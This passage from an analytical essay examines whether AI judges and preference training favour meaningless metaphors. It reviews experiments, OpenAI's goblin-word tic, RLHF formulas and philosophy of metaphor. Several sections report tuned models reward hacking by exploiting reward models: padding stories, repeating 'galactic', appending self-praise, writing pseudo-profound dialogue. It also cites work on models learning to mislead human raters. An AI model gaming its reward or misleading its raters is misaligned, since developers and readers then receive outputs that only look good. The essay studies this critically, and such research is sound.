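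The judges did better on English poetry, where metaphor matters most. They averaged about 65%, and none scored below 50%. One sample prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that uses personification or metaphor. If AI judges generally favoured empty metaphors, they should have disagreed with the annotators most on poetry. This evidence is modest, since there seem to have been about 25 English poetry pairs. The results for Chinese poetry are even less reliable. Two sequence classifiers scored 18.2% and 81.8%, which probably means two and nine correct answers out of 11.

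A reward that is unrelated to sense is less dangerous for training than one that favours nonsense, but it can still do harm. If b is zero, training does nothing to preserve meaning, and the language model will drift towards whatever else raises the score. If that is striking language, the weak claim can come true.

### Thirty texts in six tiers

Other results suggest that AI judges can recognise good prose. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to sort 30 texts into six tiers of quality, with five texts each from literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums. R1 placed 24 of them (80%) correctly, where random guessing would get about five right. It identified all five literary texts, and made the minor error of placing journalism by Joan Didion and George Orwell in the literary tier too.

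However, the tiers are also genres, and R1 could have identified several of them by format. A Reuters-style report on interest rates is recognisable as news whether or not it is well written, and so is a forum post of clipped lines that each begin with ">" recognisable as a forum post. None of the tiers contained literary nonsense, so R1 never had to distinguish it from literature.

R1's scores are more informative than its sorting. The news texts were the hardest to read by a standard formula based on sentence and word length, at about the level of the final year of American high school. The literary texts were at about seventh-grade level. Yet R1 gave the news texts about 6 out of 10 and the literary texts 9 or 10, so long words and sentences were not enough for a high score.

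Moëll concludes from R1's written reasoning that it favours "intentionality over correctness", meaning that it rewards signs of deliberate craft more than the absence of errors. An empty metaphor might benefit from this, because an odd comparison usually looks deliberate, and a judge that treats oddness as a sign of craft may reward the comparison before checking whether it makes sense.

In its reasoning, R1 also named the author or the work for six of the texts, all in the top two tiers. The four literary texts that it identified averaged 9.5, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it didn't identify, got 8. To reduce the effect of recognition on the scores, Moëll wrote new passages in the styles of the five literary authors. Over five runs they averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were also worse than the originals,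 so part of the difference was deserved.

The results for individual imitations are what we would expect if R1 detected style mainly when it was conspicuous. The passage in the style of Toni Morrison, in which a barn "remembered" and held old screams in its beams, averaged 9. Its metaphor is showy but makes sense, since terrible things evidently happened in the barn. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose narrators are known for their restraint, averaged only 5.8, and R1 usually classed it as news. But there was only one imitation of each author, and the Ishiguro passage may have been weaker writing.

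In a second study, Moëll took five well-known passages and weakened their vocabulary, rhythm, imagery, voice or structure, one at a time and then all together. This counterfactual test reverses Heilig's by removing literary qualities from good prose. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average, while making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3, simplifying the structure by 2.8, and weakening everything by 5.6. The effects varied greatly between authors. A generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4.

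The small effect of vocabulary seems to conflict with Heilig's results, because he raised GPT's ratings largely by adding unusual words. The different starting texts may explain this. A passage by Woolf keeps its structure and voice when its words are simplified, but Heilig's three bare sentences about a man in the rain have few other literary qualities, so unusual words could make a large difference to them. His extreme version also drops articles and uses fragments, which changes its structure as well as its vocabulary. Finally, the two researchers tested different models, which may respond differently to vocabulary.

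These results make it less likely that AI judges are responding only to fancy words. They don't show how much a judge's scores depend on whether a passage makes sense, because none of Moëll's changes removed a passage's meaning while keeping its style. R1's explanations aren't a reliable guide either, since it praised vocabulary in its reasoning even though simpler vocabulary hardly affected its scores. It could likewise praise a metaphor's depth when its score depended on the rhythm.

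### Do judges understand metaphors?

If AI judges can't tell whether a metaphor means anything, they might overrate empty ones. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested how well seven open models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, if someone devours a novel, it follows that they read it eagerly, but not that they ate it. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% on five sets of such questions when the prompt explained the steps of the task.

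That result may not show that the model understood the metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also replaced the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases. If the metaphors had made the questions difficult, the literal versions should have been easier, but Qwen2.5-72B's average fell to 85.9%. They conclude that performance depended less on metaphor than on surface features such as sentence length and *lexical overlap*, the number of words two sentences share.

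Other researchers had built four of the five sets, and they or their annotators usually started with one sentence and swapped a metaphor for a literal expression, or the reverse. The two sentences in a correct pair therefore shared most of their words, and a model could often guess from this overlap that one followed from the other, without considering the metaphor. The literal paraphrases changed more of the wording and so reduced the overlap. But another language model had written them, and they may have lost some of the original meaning, which would also have lowered the scores.

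One of the sets, Fig-QA, makes this shortcut less useful because it pairs metaphors that begin with the same words but have opposite meanings, and a model has to work out what each one means. The smaller model tested, Llama-3-8B, did worse on the metaphors (76.2%) than on their literal paraphrases (81.6%). Llama-3.3-70B did better on the metaphors (89.5%) than on the paraphrases (85.5%), so it apparently had no special difficulty with figurative language. Leading labs can use much stronger judges than either, so a general inability to understand metaphors is unlikely to explain why their judges would reward empty ones. That weakness could still affect developers who use small models as judges to save money.

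However, the models in these tests only had to identify the meaning of metaphors that have one, whereas a judge faced with an empty metaphor has to notice that no meaning fits. Pedinotti and colleagues (2021), cited by Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, came closer to this problem by testing whether BERT, an early language model, could distinguish metaphors from nonsense.

Skill at interpretation might even make a judge worse at detecting empty metaphors. A capable model can produce a fluent explanation of almost any sentence, including "memory is the grammar of light", just as people tend to come up with a meaning when a researcher asks for one. If the model treats its own explanation as evidence that the sentence has that meaning, it will classify very few metaphors as empty.

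A judge may also recognise nonsense and still rate it highly. Lewis Carroll made up many of the words in "Jabberwocky", and few critics would rate its literary quality lower for that. Heilig asked about literary quality, so some of the high scores could reflect a broad view of literature, especially those from a model that called his phrases a literary experiment. This explanation works less well for evaluations of an argument, because adding gibberish should not improve an argument.

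### From a rating to a reward

Heilig's ratings would matter for training if a developer asked a similar judge a similar question. DeepSeek's rubric grading and the story scoring in POLARIS come close to this. But a rubric can include criteria such as whether a comparison is clear or a story is coherent, and a judge that gives nonsense 9 out of 10 for literary quality might give it 2 for clarity.

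Training also differs from Heilig's test in that the algorithm compares a model's own answers to the same prompt, whereas he compared ornate nonsense with a deliberately plain text. At first, some of the answers may be plain and others ornate, and a judge like Heilig's would push the model towards the ornate ones. Once nearly all the answers are ornate, they differ less in style, and whether they make sense can determine which scores higher. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, a striking metaphor that makes sense (s = 3, m = 3) adds 3.6 to the score, and an equally striking empty one adds 3.0. The same judge that scores nonsense above plain prose would then push the model towards sense, as long as the model could write striking metaphors that made sense as easily as empty ones.

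This correction may be too weak to have much effect. If a judge gives only whole-number scores, answers worth 3.6 and 3.0 may often receive the same score, in which case training does not favour the one that makes sense.

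## Does preference training produce more empty metaphors?

The best-documented case of training that changed a model's metaphors comes from OpenAI, whose models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and staff started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

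This did not look alarming at first. The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff traced most of them to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose for the model, which came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

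The instructions explain part of this, since goblins are one way to be playful, but training had also encouraged them. OpenAI compared the scores that the reward for the Nerdy personality gave to answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the answers with creature words tended to score higher.

Developers applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contained the tic, the model produced it more often, and some of the model's answers then became examples for further training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

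In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

A reward for style can therefore spread a kind of metaphor well beyond the setting it was meant for. However, OpenAI does not say that human raters caused the habit, or whether people's judgments went into the reward, which was meant to encourage a personality. The case also doesn't show that the metaphors made no sense, because OpenAI counted words and nobody asked readers what the goblins meant. A programmer who reads that a little goblin is hiding in the code will probably think of a small, troublesome bug.

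### How a reward changes the mix

The penalty that keeps a tuned model close to its starting point has a weight, β. If training found the best possible balance between that penalty and a high average reward, the tuned model would write a text y with probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y and r(y) is its reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after working out the right-hand side for every text, one scales the results to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the rewards change the probabilities. The formula is standard, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a version of it to explain why tuned models give such similar answers.

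Suppose that a model, when asked for a sentence about grief, writes a plain one 60% of the time, a striking one that makes sense 30% of the time, and a striking but empty one 10% of the time. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that the raters care much more about how striking a sentence is than about whether it makes sense.

| Sentence | Share before | Reward | exp(r/β) | Share before × exp(r/β) | Share after |
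|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 18% |
| Striking, makes sense | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 67% |
| Striking, empty | 10% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.50 | 15% |

Readers would see empty sentences 50% more often after tuning. Yet the share of striking sentences that are empty falls from 25% to 18%, because striking sentences that make sense earned a slightly higher reward than empty ones. Both results fit the weak claim.

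Under the strong claim, the empty sentence would have the highest reward. If its reward were 1.2 instead of 0.8, empty sentences would rise to 28% of all sentences and from 25% to 33% of the striking ones. In this formula, their share of striking sentences can rise only if they get a higher reward than the other striking sentences. Finding more empty metaphors in a tuned model therefore supports the weak claim at most, unless empty metaphors also make up a larger share of the striking ones than before tuning.

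The example also weakens a condition from the start of this report, that striking metaphors must be harder to write when they make sense. Here the model starts out writing sensible metaphors three times as often as empty ones, but the empty ones still become more common because they beat the plain sentences by a wide margin.

That condition matters more when training is stronger. With β at 0.1 and the original rewards, sensible striking sentences would make up about 96% of the total, and empty ones would fall to 4%, below their starting share. But this assumes that the model can learn to produce one kind without the other. If it can learn only a general habit of writing striking sentences, a quarter of them will still be empty however long it trains. Empty sentences would then rise from about 20% of the total at β = 0.5 to about 25% at β = 0.1.

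### Jars of laughter

Companies rarely publish the judgments they train on, so critics have mostly inferred what those judgments reward from the models' prose. *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a 2025 post by the blogger nostalgebraist about DeepSeek-R1's fiction, borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy move that immediately catches the reader's attention. Scott Alexander took up the argument in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with examples from R1 and an unreleased OpenAI model trained for fiction.

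Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, catalogued patterns that several models share in their fiction. One is to join something abstract to something concrete. In one story, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". In another, the narrator introduces absence and latency "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". The two writers also complain of cliché. Everything in these stories, they say, is a shadow, an echo, a whisper or a heartbeat, as if the model were picking from 20 or 30 stock images.

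Alexander argues that a model of limited ability, under strong pressure to please, learns a few simple tricks that work on untrained readers. It needs only a short list of words that sound good, a template for joining an abstract noun to a concrete one, and a rough sense of where to put the result. Minimally trained raters then prefer the output, and training reinforces it. His example, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary for about half a second, until the reader realises that it means nothing.

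He compares this with a Kenyan school examination. In an essay he quotes, a former pupil recalls learning lists of "wow words" because markers gave credit for a wide vocabulary. Pupils wrote that people "trudged wearily" or "strode purposefully" instead of walked. The comparison works for showy language but not for empty language, since "trudged wearily" has a clear meaning.

This account of the models is an inference, since Alexander says only that both were "likely" trained through RLHF and he had no access to the judgments involved. He also calls R1 small even by early 2025 standards, although its 671 billion parameters made it one of the largest open models of the time. Limited ability may still have contributed, but R1's size is weak evidence for that.

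Alexander also appears to have invented his clearest example of a meaningless metaphor. The models' own metaphors make more sense. The laughter belongs to a summer that the characters remember as their best, and amber is warm in colour and preserves things. Alexander concedes that one line he quotes, about emotions "dyed and draped over sentences", more or less makes sense, and that the trouble is having to read something like it every three sentences. This evidence suggests that the models overused a striking device, but that isn't enough to support either claim.

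### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters tend to favour conventional text, perhaps because people like what is familiar and easy to process. This *typicality bias* should push models the other way. To test for it, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness. Then they used a *base model*, one trained only to continue text, with no later tuning, to measure how probable each answer was per token.

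Answers that were more probable under the base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* models this by adding α · log p₀(y) to the reward, and estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers had otherwise equal rewards but one's tokens were on average about 1.5 times as probable as the other's, raters would prefer it about 56% of the time.

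That is a slight preference, but training can amplify it. With the extra term in the reward, the formula for the tuned model becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β,

and r(y) is now the reward apart from familiarity. To see the effect on the example about grief, treat each kind of sentence as a single sentence and set α and β both to 0.5. Then γ is 2, and training squares the starting probabilities. The plain sentence ends up at 34%, the striking and sensible one at 62%, and the empty one at under 5%, instead of 15%. The empty sentence does badly because it was the least probable to begin with.

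If most raters have this bias, preference training should produce cliché, which the writers who edited AI paragraphs complained about more often than purple prose. HelpSteer consists of ordinary chatbot answers, though, and someone rating a poem may have more patience with the unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues also suggest leaving nonsensical answers out of their analysis because a well-trained model is unlikely to produce them, so their theory is about which of several meaningful texts a model will choose.

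The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. "Silence was the heartbeat of the void" uses two of the stock images in the catalogue and follows a common pattern, so a model trained on a lot of bad poetry may assign it a fairly high probability. Its meaning is also unclear. Raters who like familiar text could reward an empty metaphor like this one while rejecting a fresh one that takes some thought.

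### Before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned versions shows most clearly what training changes. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) did this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models. Each family includes a base model, a version after *supervised fine-tuning* (in which the model imitates example answers), and a version after DPO. The researchers had each version write up to 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the stories were.

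After supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any preferences, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. Typicality bias predicts a drop like this, but during preference training. DPO instead slightly reversed the drop, to 7.0% in OLMo-2 and 24.0% in Zephyr. The stories did become more typical with DPO by another measure, which is how much more familiar each story is to the family's own final model than to its base model. However, that measure partly reflects a style specific to the model family.

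A follow-up experiment is relevant to whether less predictable writing makes less sense. The researchers tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr's final model. Asking for improbable stories had no measurable effect, but raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, worked. Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories also worked. They then scored eight pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or less out of 5 because their logic broke down, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. In one of the low-scoring stories, a map shows a river, and a character then asks how the river can be missing from it.

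So this model produced surprising text more easily when the text didn't have to make sense. The evidence is weak, because the only readers were the two researchers, who had picked four of the pairs for being extreme. A stronger model might easily write text that is surprising and also makes sense.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used every version as a judge, and found that the wording of the question could lead a model to choose nonsense. They paired each real story with a copy whose words were in random order. When asked which text was better, all seven models chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, both base models still chose the real story, but every tuned model failed the test. Most of the tuned models chose whichever text came first. The supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

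Here a judge preferred the less meaningful of two texts with the same vocabulary, which is close to the pattern the strong claim describes. But scrambling destroys grammar as well as sense, so the texts were not otherwise equally well written. The model was also small and old, and after DPO it chose the scrambled text only 60% of the time. The practical risk is for developers who reward creativity with a cheap judge and never check what it scores as creative.

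In a larger model, preference training did reduce variation in style beyond the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four successive versions of OLMo 32B continue more than 3,000 published stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*. In the continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. The ratio fell to 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.49 after DPO. The share of emotionally neutral sentences rose from about 13% in the base model to 45% in the final version, compared with 29% in the human originals.

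A model that writes every story in the same style will repeat its habits across stories, so uniformity could make an occasional empty metaphor a recurring one. The increase in neutral sentences is harder to reconcile with a model that has learned to write showy prose. However, Li and colleagues did not count metaphors, and a sentence can be figurative without expressing strong emotion. They also can't tell whether the annotators' preferences or something else in the training data caused the change.

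### From a favourite word to a habit

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, linked a change in a model's use of single words, not metaphors, to raters' choices. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and compared the words in the continuations. The tuned model used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" about 84 times as often. Such multiples exaggerate the change, because the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

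The researchers then tested whether people like these words. The tuned model wrote many versions of 50 abstracts, and the researchers selected 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version had far more of these words. They recruited 400 people from the Global South to resemble the workforce that often rates text for AI companies. After they dropped careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the version with more of these words.

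Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a difference in reward of about 0.1. In the formula for the tuned model, this difference makes a text about 1.2 times as likely if β is 0.5, about 2.6 times as likely if it is 0.1, and more than 100 times as likely if it is 0.02. A preference too slight for any rater to notice can therefore become an obvious pattern in the tuned model's writing if the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak.

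The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, fits less well. When the wordier version contained the word, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have grown tired of the word by 2025. Or their preferences may never have explained its rise, since the tuned version of Llama differs from the base version in more than preference training.

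Tuning can also remove a mannerism. Alexander counts the em dash among the easy signs of sophistication, so on his account preference training should make it more common. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays, while the tuned version used none in 9,241. Four is a small count, but the result is a reason not to assume that training amplifies every showy habit. The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that another base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human style in English. This suggests that tuning generally moves style away from the human average, but it doesn't show whether a given mannerism will become more or less common.

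### Counting figures of speech

Direct counts of figurative language come from comparisons between models and people. In *StoryScope* (2026), AI stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors 81% of the time, compared with 38% for human stories. AI stories named emotions explicitly 8% of the time, compared with 29% for human stories. For example, a human author might write that a character was afraid, while a model describes a tightening chest, a cold sweat and dimming lamplight.

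*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared how often six models used similes, metaphors, antitheses and hyperboles. GPT-4.1 used the most of these figures, and all 100 of its texts contained a simile. Two annotators labelled the figures by hand because Claude and GPT-4o were too inconsistent at recognising similes and metaphors to automate the work.

These figures support the idea that preference training could produce more empty metaphors simply by producing more metaphors. But they do not separate the effect of preference training from other differences between chatbots and people. The metaphors for fear are also easy to understand, since a tight chest is a familiar sign of fear. If AI fiction in general resembles these examples, its metaphors will bore readers more often than they confuse them.

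### Training on readers' votes

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an already tuned open model, for another 200 steps to write short stories. The reward came from a reward model fitted to human choices between stories. Those choices were inferred in *LitBench* (2025) from reader votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The voters were unpaid and read the stories for pleasure.

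The reward rose throughout training, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, graded by an AI judge, rose to 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in 2022 as over-optimisation. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure declines.

In a second run, the researchers tried to catch the problem as it developed. Every five steps, they used another language model, GLM 5.2, to check 32 recent stories and their rewards for flaws that the higher-scoring stories shared. Once it found a flaw, a judge checked every new story for it and deducted 0.5 from the reward of any that had it. With these penalties, the benchmark score reached 62.1 and finished at 60.5.

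The first flaw that GLM 5.2 identified, at step 10, was "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict or repeat one another and seem deep but have no coherent meaning. In the example, one character says "I want to die" and another replies "You are dead." Such dialogue closely resembles the empty metaphor, and it appeared in stories that a reward model based on human votes had scored above the average for their prompts.

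It does not show that human preferences rewarded emptiness. GLM 5.2 was instructed to look for tricks that the reward model wrongly rewarded, so it was likely to describe what it found in those terms. A flaw needed to appear in stories for only two different prompts to qualify. Ten steps is also very early in training, and the model may already have had the habit from its previous training. No one rewrote the dialogue to make sense and checked whether the reward went up or down, so the high scores may have had nothing to do with the dialogue. The exchange may even make sense, since a character in hell could well want to die and learn that it is too late.

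Most of the 14 other flaws had little to do with a lack of meaning. The stories ran too long, raised the stakes to a cosmic scale, and added sentimental epilogues. By the end of the run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. GLM 5.2 did flag one use of metaphor, at step 85, but for being too obvious rather than meaningless. An entire imaginary society served as a transparent allegory for a single lesson about pain or connection.

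At step 15, GLM 5.2 flagged garbled fragments in the higher-scoring stories, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence. No reader would find these impressive, so the reward model probably scored the stories highly for the rest of their text, despite the fragments. An empty metaphor could survive training in the same way, even if nobody preferred it.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another model trained on creative writing. When trained with a conventional reward model, the model learned to write longer answers and to append explanations and praise of its own work. These additions were on average about seven times as long as those from a model trained with a generative reward model. Length and self-praise are easier to exploit than metaphor because a model can add them to any answer. Senseless metaphors are harder to detect, so they could be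 common in both sets of stories and still be missed by a search for flaws as large as an extra epilogue.

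## Is it reward hacking or a matter of taste?

Baldo and colleagues assumed that pseudo-profound dialogue is a fault when they deducted points for it. A reader who enjoys such dialogue could reply that the reward model was right and the penalty was wrong. A preference for obscure metaphors is reward hacking only if the reward fails to measure what it should, so anyone who calls it that has to say what the reward should have measured.

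### Three possible targets

For factual questions, the target is fairly clear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The *oracle reward* is what developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The *human reward* is the verdict of individual raters who are short of time. The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of the human reward, usually a reward model. A language model can learn tricks that exploit the imitation but would fool no person, or tricks that fool people too.

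The word "galactic" in almost every one of Baldo and colleagues' stories probably exploited only the reward model, since it is hard to believe that Reddit readers wanted it every time. An empty metaphor that raters sincerely admire would be a trick on the raters themselves, if it is a trick at all. That depends on what plays the part of the oracle reward, and for a metaphor there are at least three candidates:

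- the rater's first liking
- the judgment that the rater would keep after trying to explain the metaphor
- an expert's judgment

A rater might prefer any of three lines to a plain sentence. Alexander's "granite conundrum" loses its appeal as soon as a reader tries to explain it. The surrealist poet Paul Éluard wrote that the earth is blue like an orange, and a rater might fail to explain this but like it just as much after trying. The line about emotions "dyed and draped over sentences" makes sense but becomes tiresome with repetition. The table shows whether the rater's preference would count as hacked in each case.

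| Line | If the target is first liking | If the target is liking that survives an attempt to explain | If the target is expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite conundrum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blue like an orange | No | No | No |
| Emotions dyed and draped | No | No | Yes, if experts are tired of such lines |

If the goal is only for raters to like a metaphor on first reading, then a metaphor they like can't be reward hacking, because it meets the goal by definition. That goal may be good enough for a birthday card, but it is hard to defend for an explanation of a tax rule, because a reader who enjoys the comparison but can't say what it means hasn't learned the rule.

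The judgment a reader still holds after trying to explain a metaphor is closest to what Wen and colleagues mean by an oracle. It comes from the same sort of person who liked the metaphor at first, but one who has had more time and looked harder. Using this judgment as the oracle assumes that trying to explain a metaphor is a fair way to examine it, which some philosophers would dispute.

### Must a metaphor have a paraphrase?

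Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, argues that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. He says metaphors resist paraphrase because "there is nothing there to paraphrase". For example, a critic once called Tolstoy "a great moralizing infant". According to Davidson, this is literally false, because the adult Tolstoy was not an infant, but it leads readers to notice ways in which he resembled one.

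He argues partly by comparing metaphors with similes. Someone who writes "Tolstoy was like an infant" states only that there is a likeness, and we have to find it ourselves. Nobody thinks this simile has a hidden meaning, so we don't need one to explain how the corresponding metaphor draws attention to the same likeness. He also considers dead metaphors. "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry, but when the metaphor was alive, it made people picture fire in the eyes or smoke coming out of the ears. If the living metaphor had had a second meaning, the dead one should have kept it.

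His last argument matters most for raters. There is no clear limit to what a metaphor makes us notice, and much of it can't be stated. Someone looking at the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit may suddenly see it as a duck, but no sentence expresses what they see. So a rater who admires a metaphor but can't say what it means may have responded to it correctly.

But Davidson doesn't excuse every obscure phrase. He accepts that a metaphor has a point, that further words can bring it out, and that a critic's paraphrase can help other readers see what the critic sees. His view doesn't support a rater who admires a phrase but notices nothing new about its topic. He even says there are no unsuccessful metaphors, "just as there are no unfunny jokes", so a phrase that achieves nothing would not count as a metaphor.

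The philosopher Max Black, whose views were among the main ones Davidson argued against, did think that metaphors could fail. His *More about metaphor* (1977) gives "A chair is a syllogism" as an example of one that fails, at least without a specially constructed context. He believed that some metaphors give insight into "how things are". On his account, when we hear that man is a wolf, we apply commonplace beliefs about wolves to people, which brings out some human features and hides others. In a 1962 passage that Davidson quotes, Black says that a literal paraphrase of a metaphor always loses some of its insight, not just its charm.

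So neither Black nor Davidson expects a complete paraphrase, and their dispute matters less to a rater than it first seems. Black would ask what the metaphor tells us about its topic, and Davidson would ask what it makes us notice. A rater who can answer neither question has no reason, on either view, to think the metaphor works.

The philosopher Stanley Cavell sets a stricter standard. He explains "Juliet is the sun" by saying that Romeo's day begins with her, that she is the warmth of his world, "and so on". In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor*, he says that if he couldn't give an explanation like this, that would be "a perfect reason" to suppose that he didn't know what the metaphor meant.

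Hills (2008), in *Problems of Paraphrase*, defends paraphrase by pointing out that writers often paraphrase their own metaphors. Pascal calls man a reed, the feeblest thing in nature, and then explains that a vapour or a drop of water is enough to kill him. Since Pascal did this himself, paraphrase can't always lose the spirit of a metaphor. But Hills thinks Cavell may go too far, because some people understand metaphors perfectly well but lack the skill to paraphrase them. A paraphrase can also be roughly correct and still miss the spirit. Hills quotes Orwell's parody of Ecclesiastes, in which "the race is not to the swift" becomes a remark about success in "competitive activities".

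Surrealist writing is the hardest case for anyone who demands a paraphrase. According to Hills, the critic Yvor Winters thought that good poems can always be paraphrased, and he regarded surrealism and several related movements as a flight from intelligibility. Cavell agreed that much modern poetry can't be paraphrased, but he concluded that some of its language isn't metaphor and can be understood in other ways. Hills illustrates this with the philosopher Cora Diamond, who stood on a ledge behind a waterfall and could describe the experience only by saying something like "Now I know what 'down' means!", though she had known the word since childhood. One can explain her remark by describing the ledge and the thundering water until the listener can imagine wanting to say it too.

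A line by a language model could work in the same way if the text around it builds a similar experience. Raters who like such a line haven't been fooled, even if they can't paraphrase it. This defence applies to poems and stories, but hardly to an obscure comparison that suddenly appears in an answer about tax.

### A clear image

*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* quotes a different standard from George Orwell, who wrote that the "sole aim of a metaphor is to call up a visual image". But a metaphor can call up an image and still make no sense.

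A commenter on the post *LLMs and Literature* had asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a fantasy story about a girl with feline features, and in its second paragraph the sunlight takes the form of "long golden razors". The image is clear enough. The commenter then tried to work out what the razors say about the light:

- They might mean that the light has very sharp edges, but the sun is a disk and not a point, so its shadows blur.
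- They might threaten the old silk in the scene, but the danger to the silk comes from the girl's claws.
- They might mean that the light is dazzling, but a cat's pupils would be narrow slits by then.

The commenter concluded that the phrase "sounds pretty" and that "razors" is meaningless, then asked whether they had missed something. They may have, because light through a narrow window falls in thin, bright strips that look a little like blades.

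The same commenter praised another comparison in the story, between a character's face and a cliff. It works because a cliff is hard to read as well as to climb, and the story then describes the face as perfectly legible to anyone who can read geology. The commenter also finished the story and thought it better than most amateur fan fiction. So a reader can stop liking a phrase and still like the text.

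### The letter with a third meaning

The *Wolf Hall* pair in the *New York Times* quiz provides a longer example of readers disagreeing about sense. In Claude's passage, a man has learned to write letters with a surface meaning for anyone who intercepts them, a true meaning for the recipient, and "a third meaning, hidden even from himself". Claude calls ambiguity a means of survival and ends by observing that a man who spoke plainly "would not speak for long". The passage contains little metaphor, but readers face the same question as they do with a metaphor, which is whether an impressive sentence makes sense.

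*Problems with AI prose* argues that each sentence in Mantel's original justifies the one before, while none of Claude's seven sentences justifies any other. That seems too harsh, since the risk of interception is a reason to disguise one's meaning, and the last sentence gives a reason to call ambiguity survival. The third meaning is the weak point, because the man is supposed to have learned to write in all these ways at once, and it is odd to say that he has learned to convey something he doesn't know about.

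A commenter admired the passage, and the third meaning most of all, and proposed several readings:

- Great poets often say that they aren't entirely sure what they mean.
- The man can't admit to himself what he really means.
- The "letter" could be a letter of the alphabet.
- The passage is a letter from Claude to the rest of us, about having to hide how it talks, even from itself.

The commenter cheerfully admits to doing this on purpose, finding meanings "each less obvious than the next" because the passage leads readers to expect them.

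The reading in which the man deceives himself fits the passage well and fixes its weak point, because a courtier who has never admitted a disloyal thought to himself can't confess it under questioning. The remark about poets explains how a meaning could be hidden from a writer, but not how that would help him survive. Taking "letter" to mean a letter of the alphabet doesn't work, because nobody can intercept one. The last reading depends on knowing that Claude wrote the passage, which readers weren't told when they chose.

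The passage passed the test of explanation for this commenter, who tried to say what it meant and still thought it "really good". The post's author never liked it, so they had no good opinion to withdraw. We don't know whether it would pass for the 44% of quiz takers who preferred it to Mantel's, because the quiz had no question about what the third meaning was.

### Finding sense and supplying it

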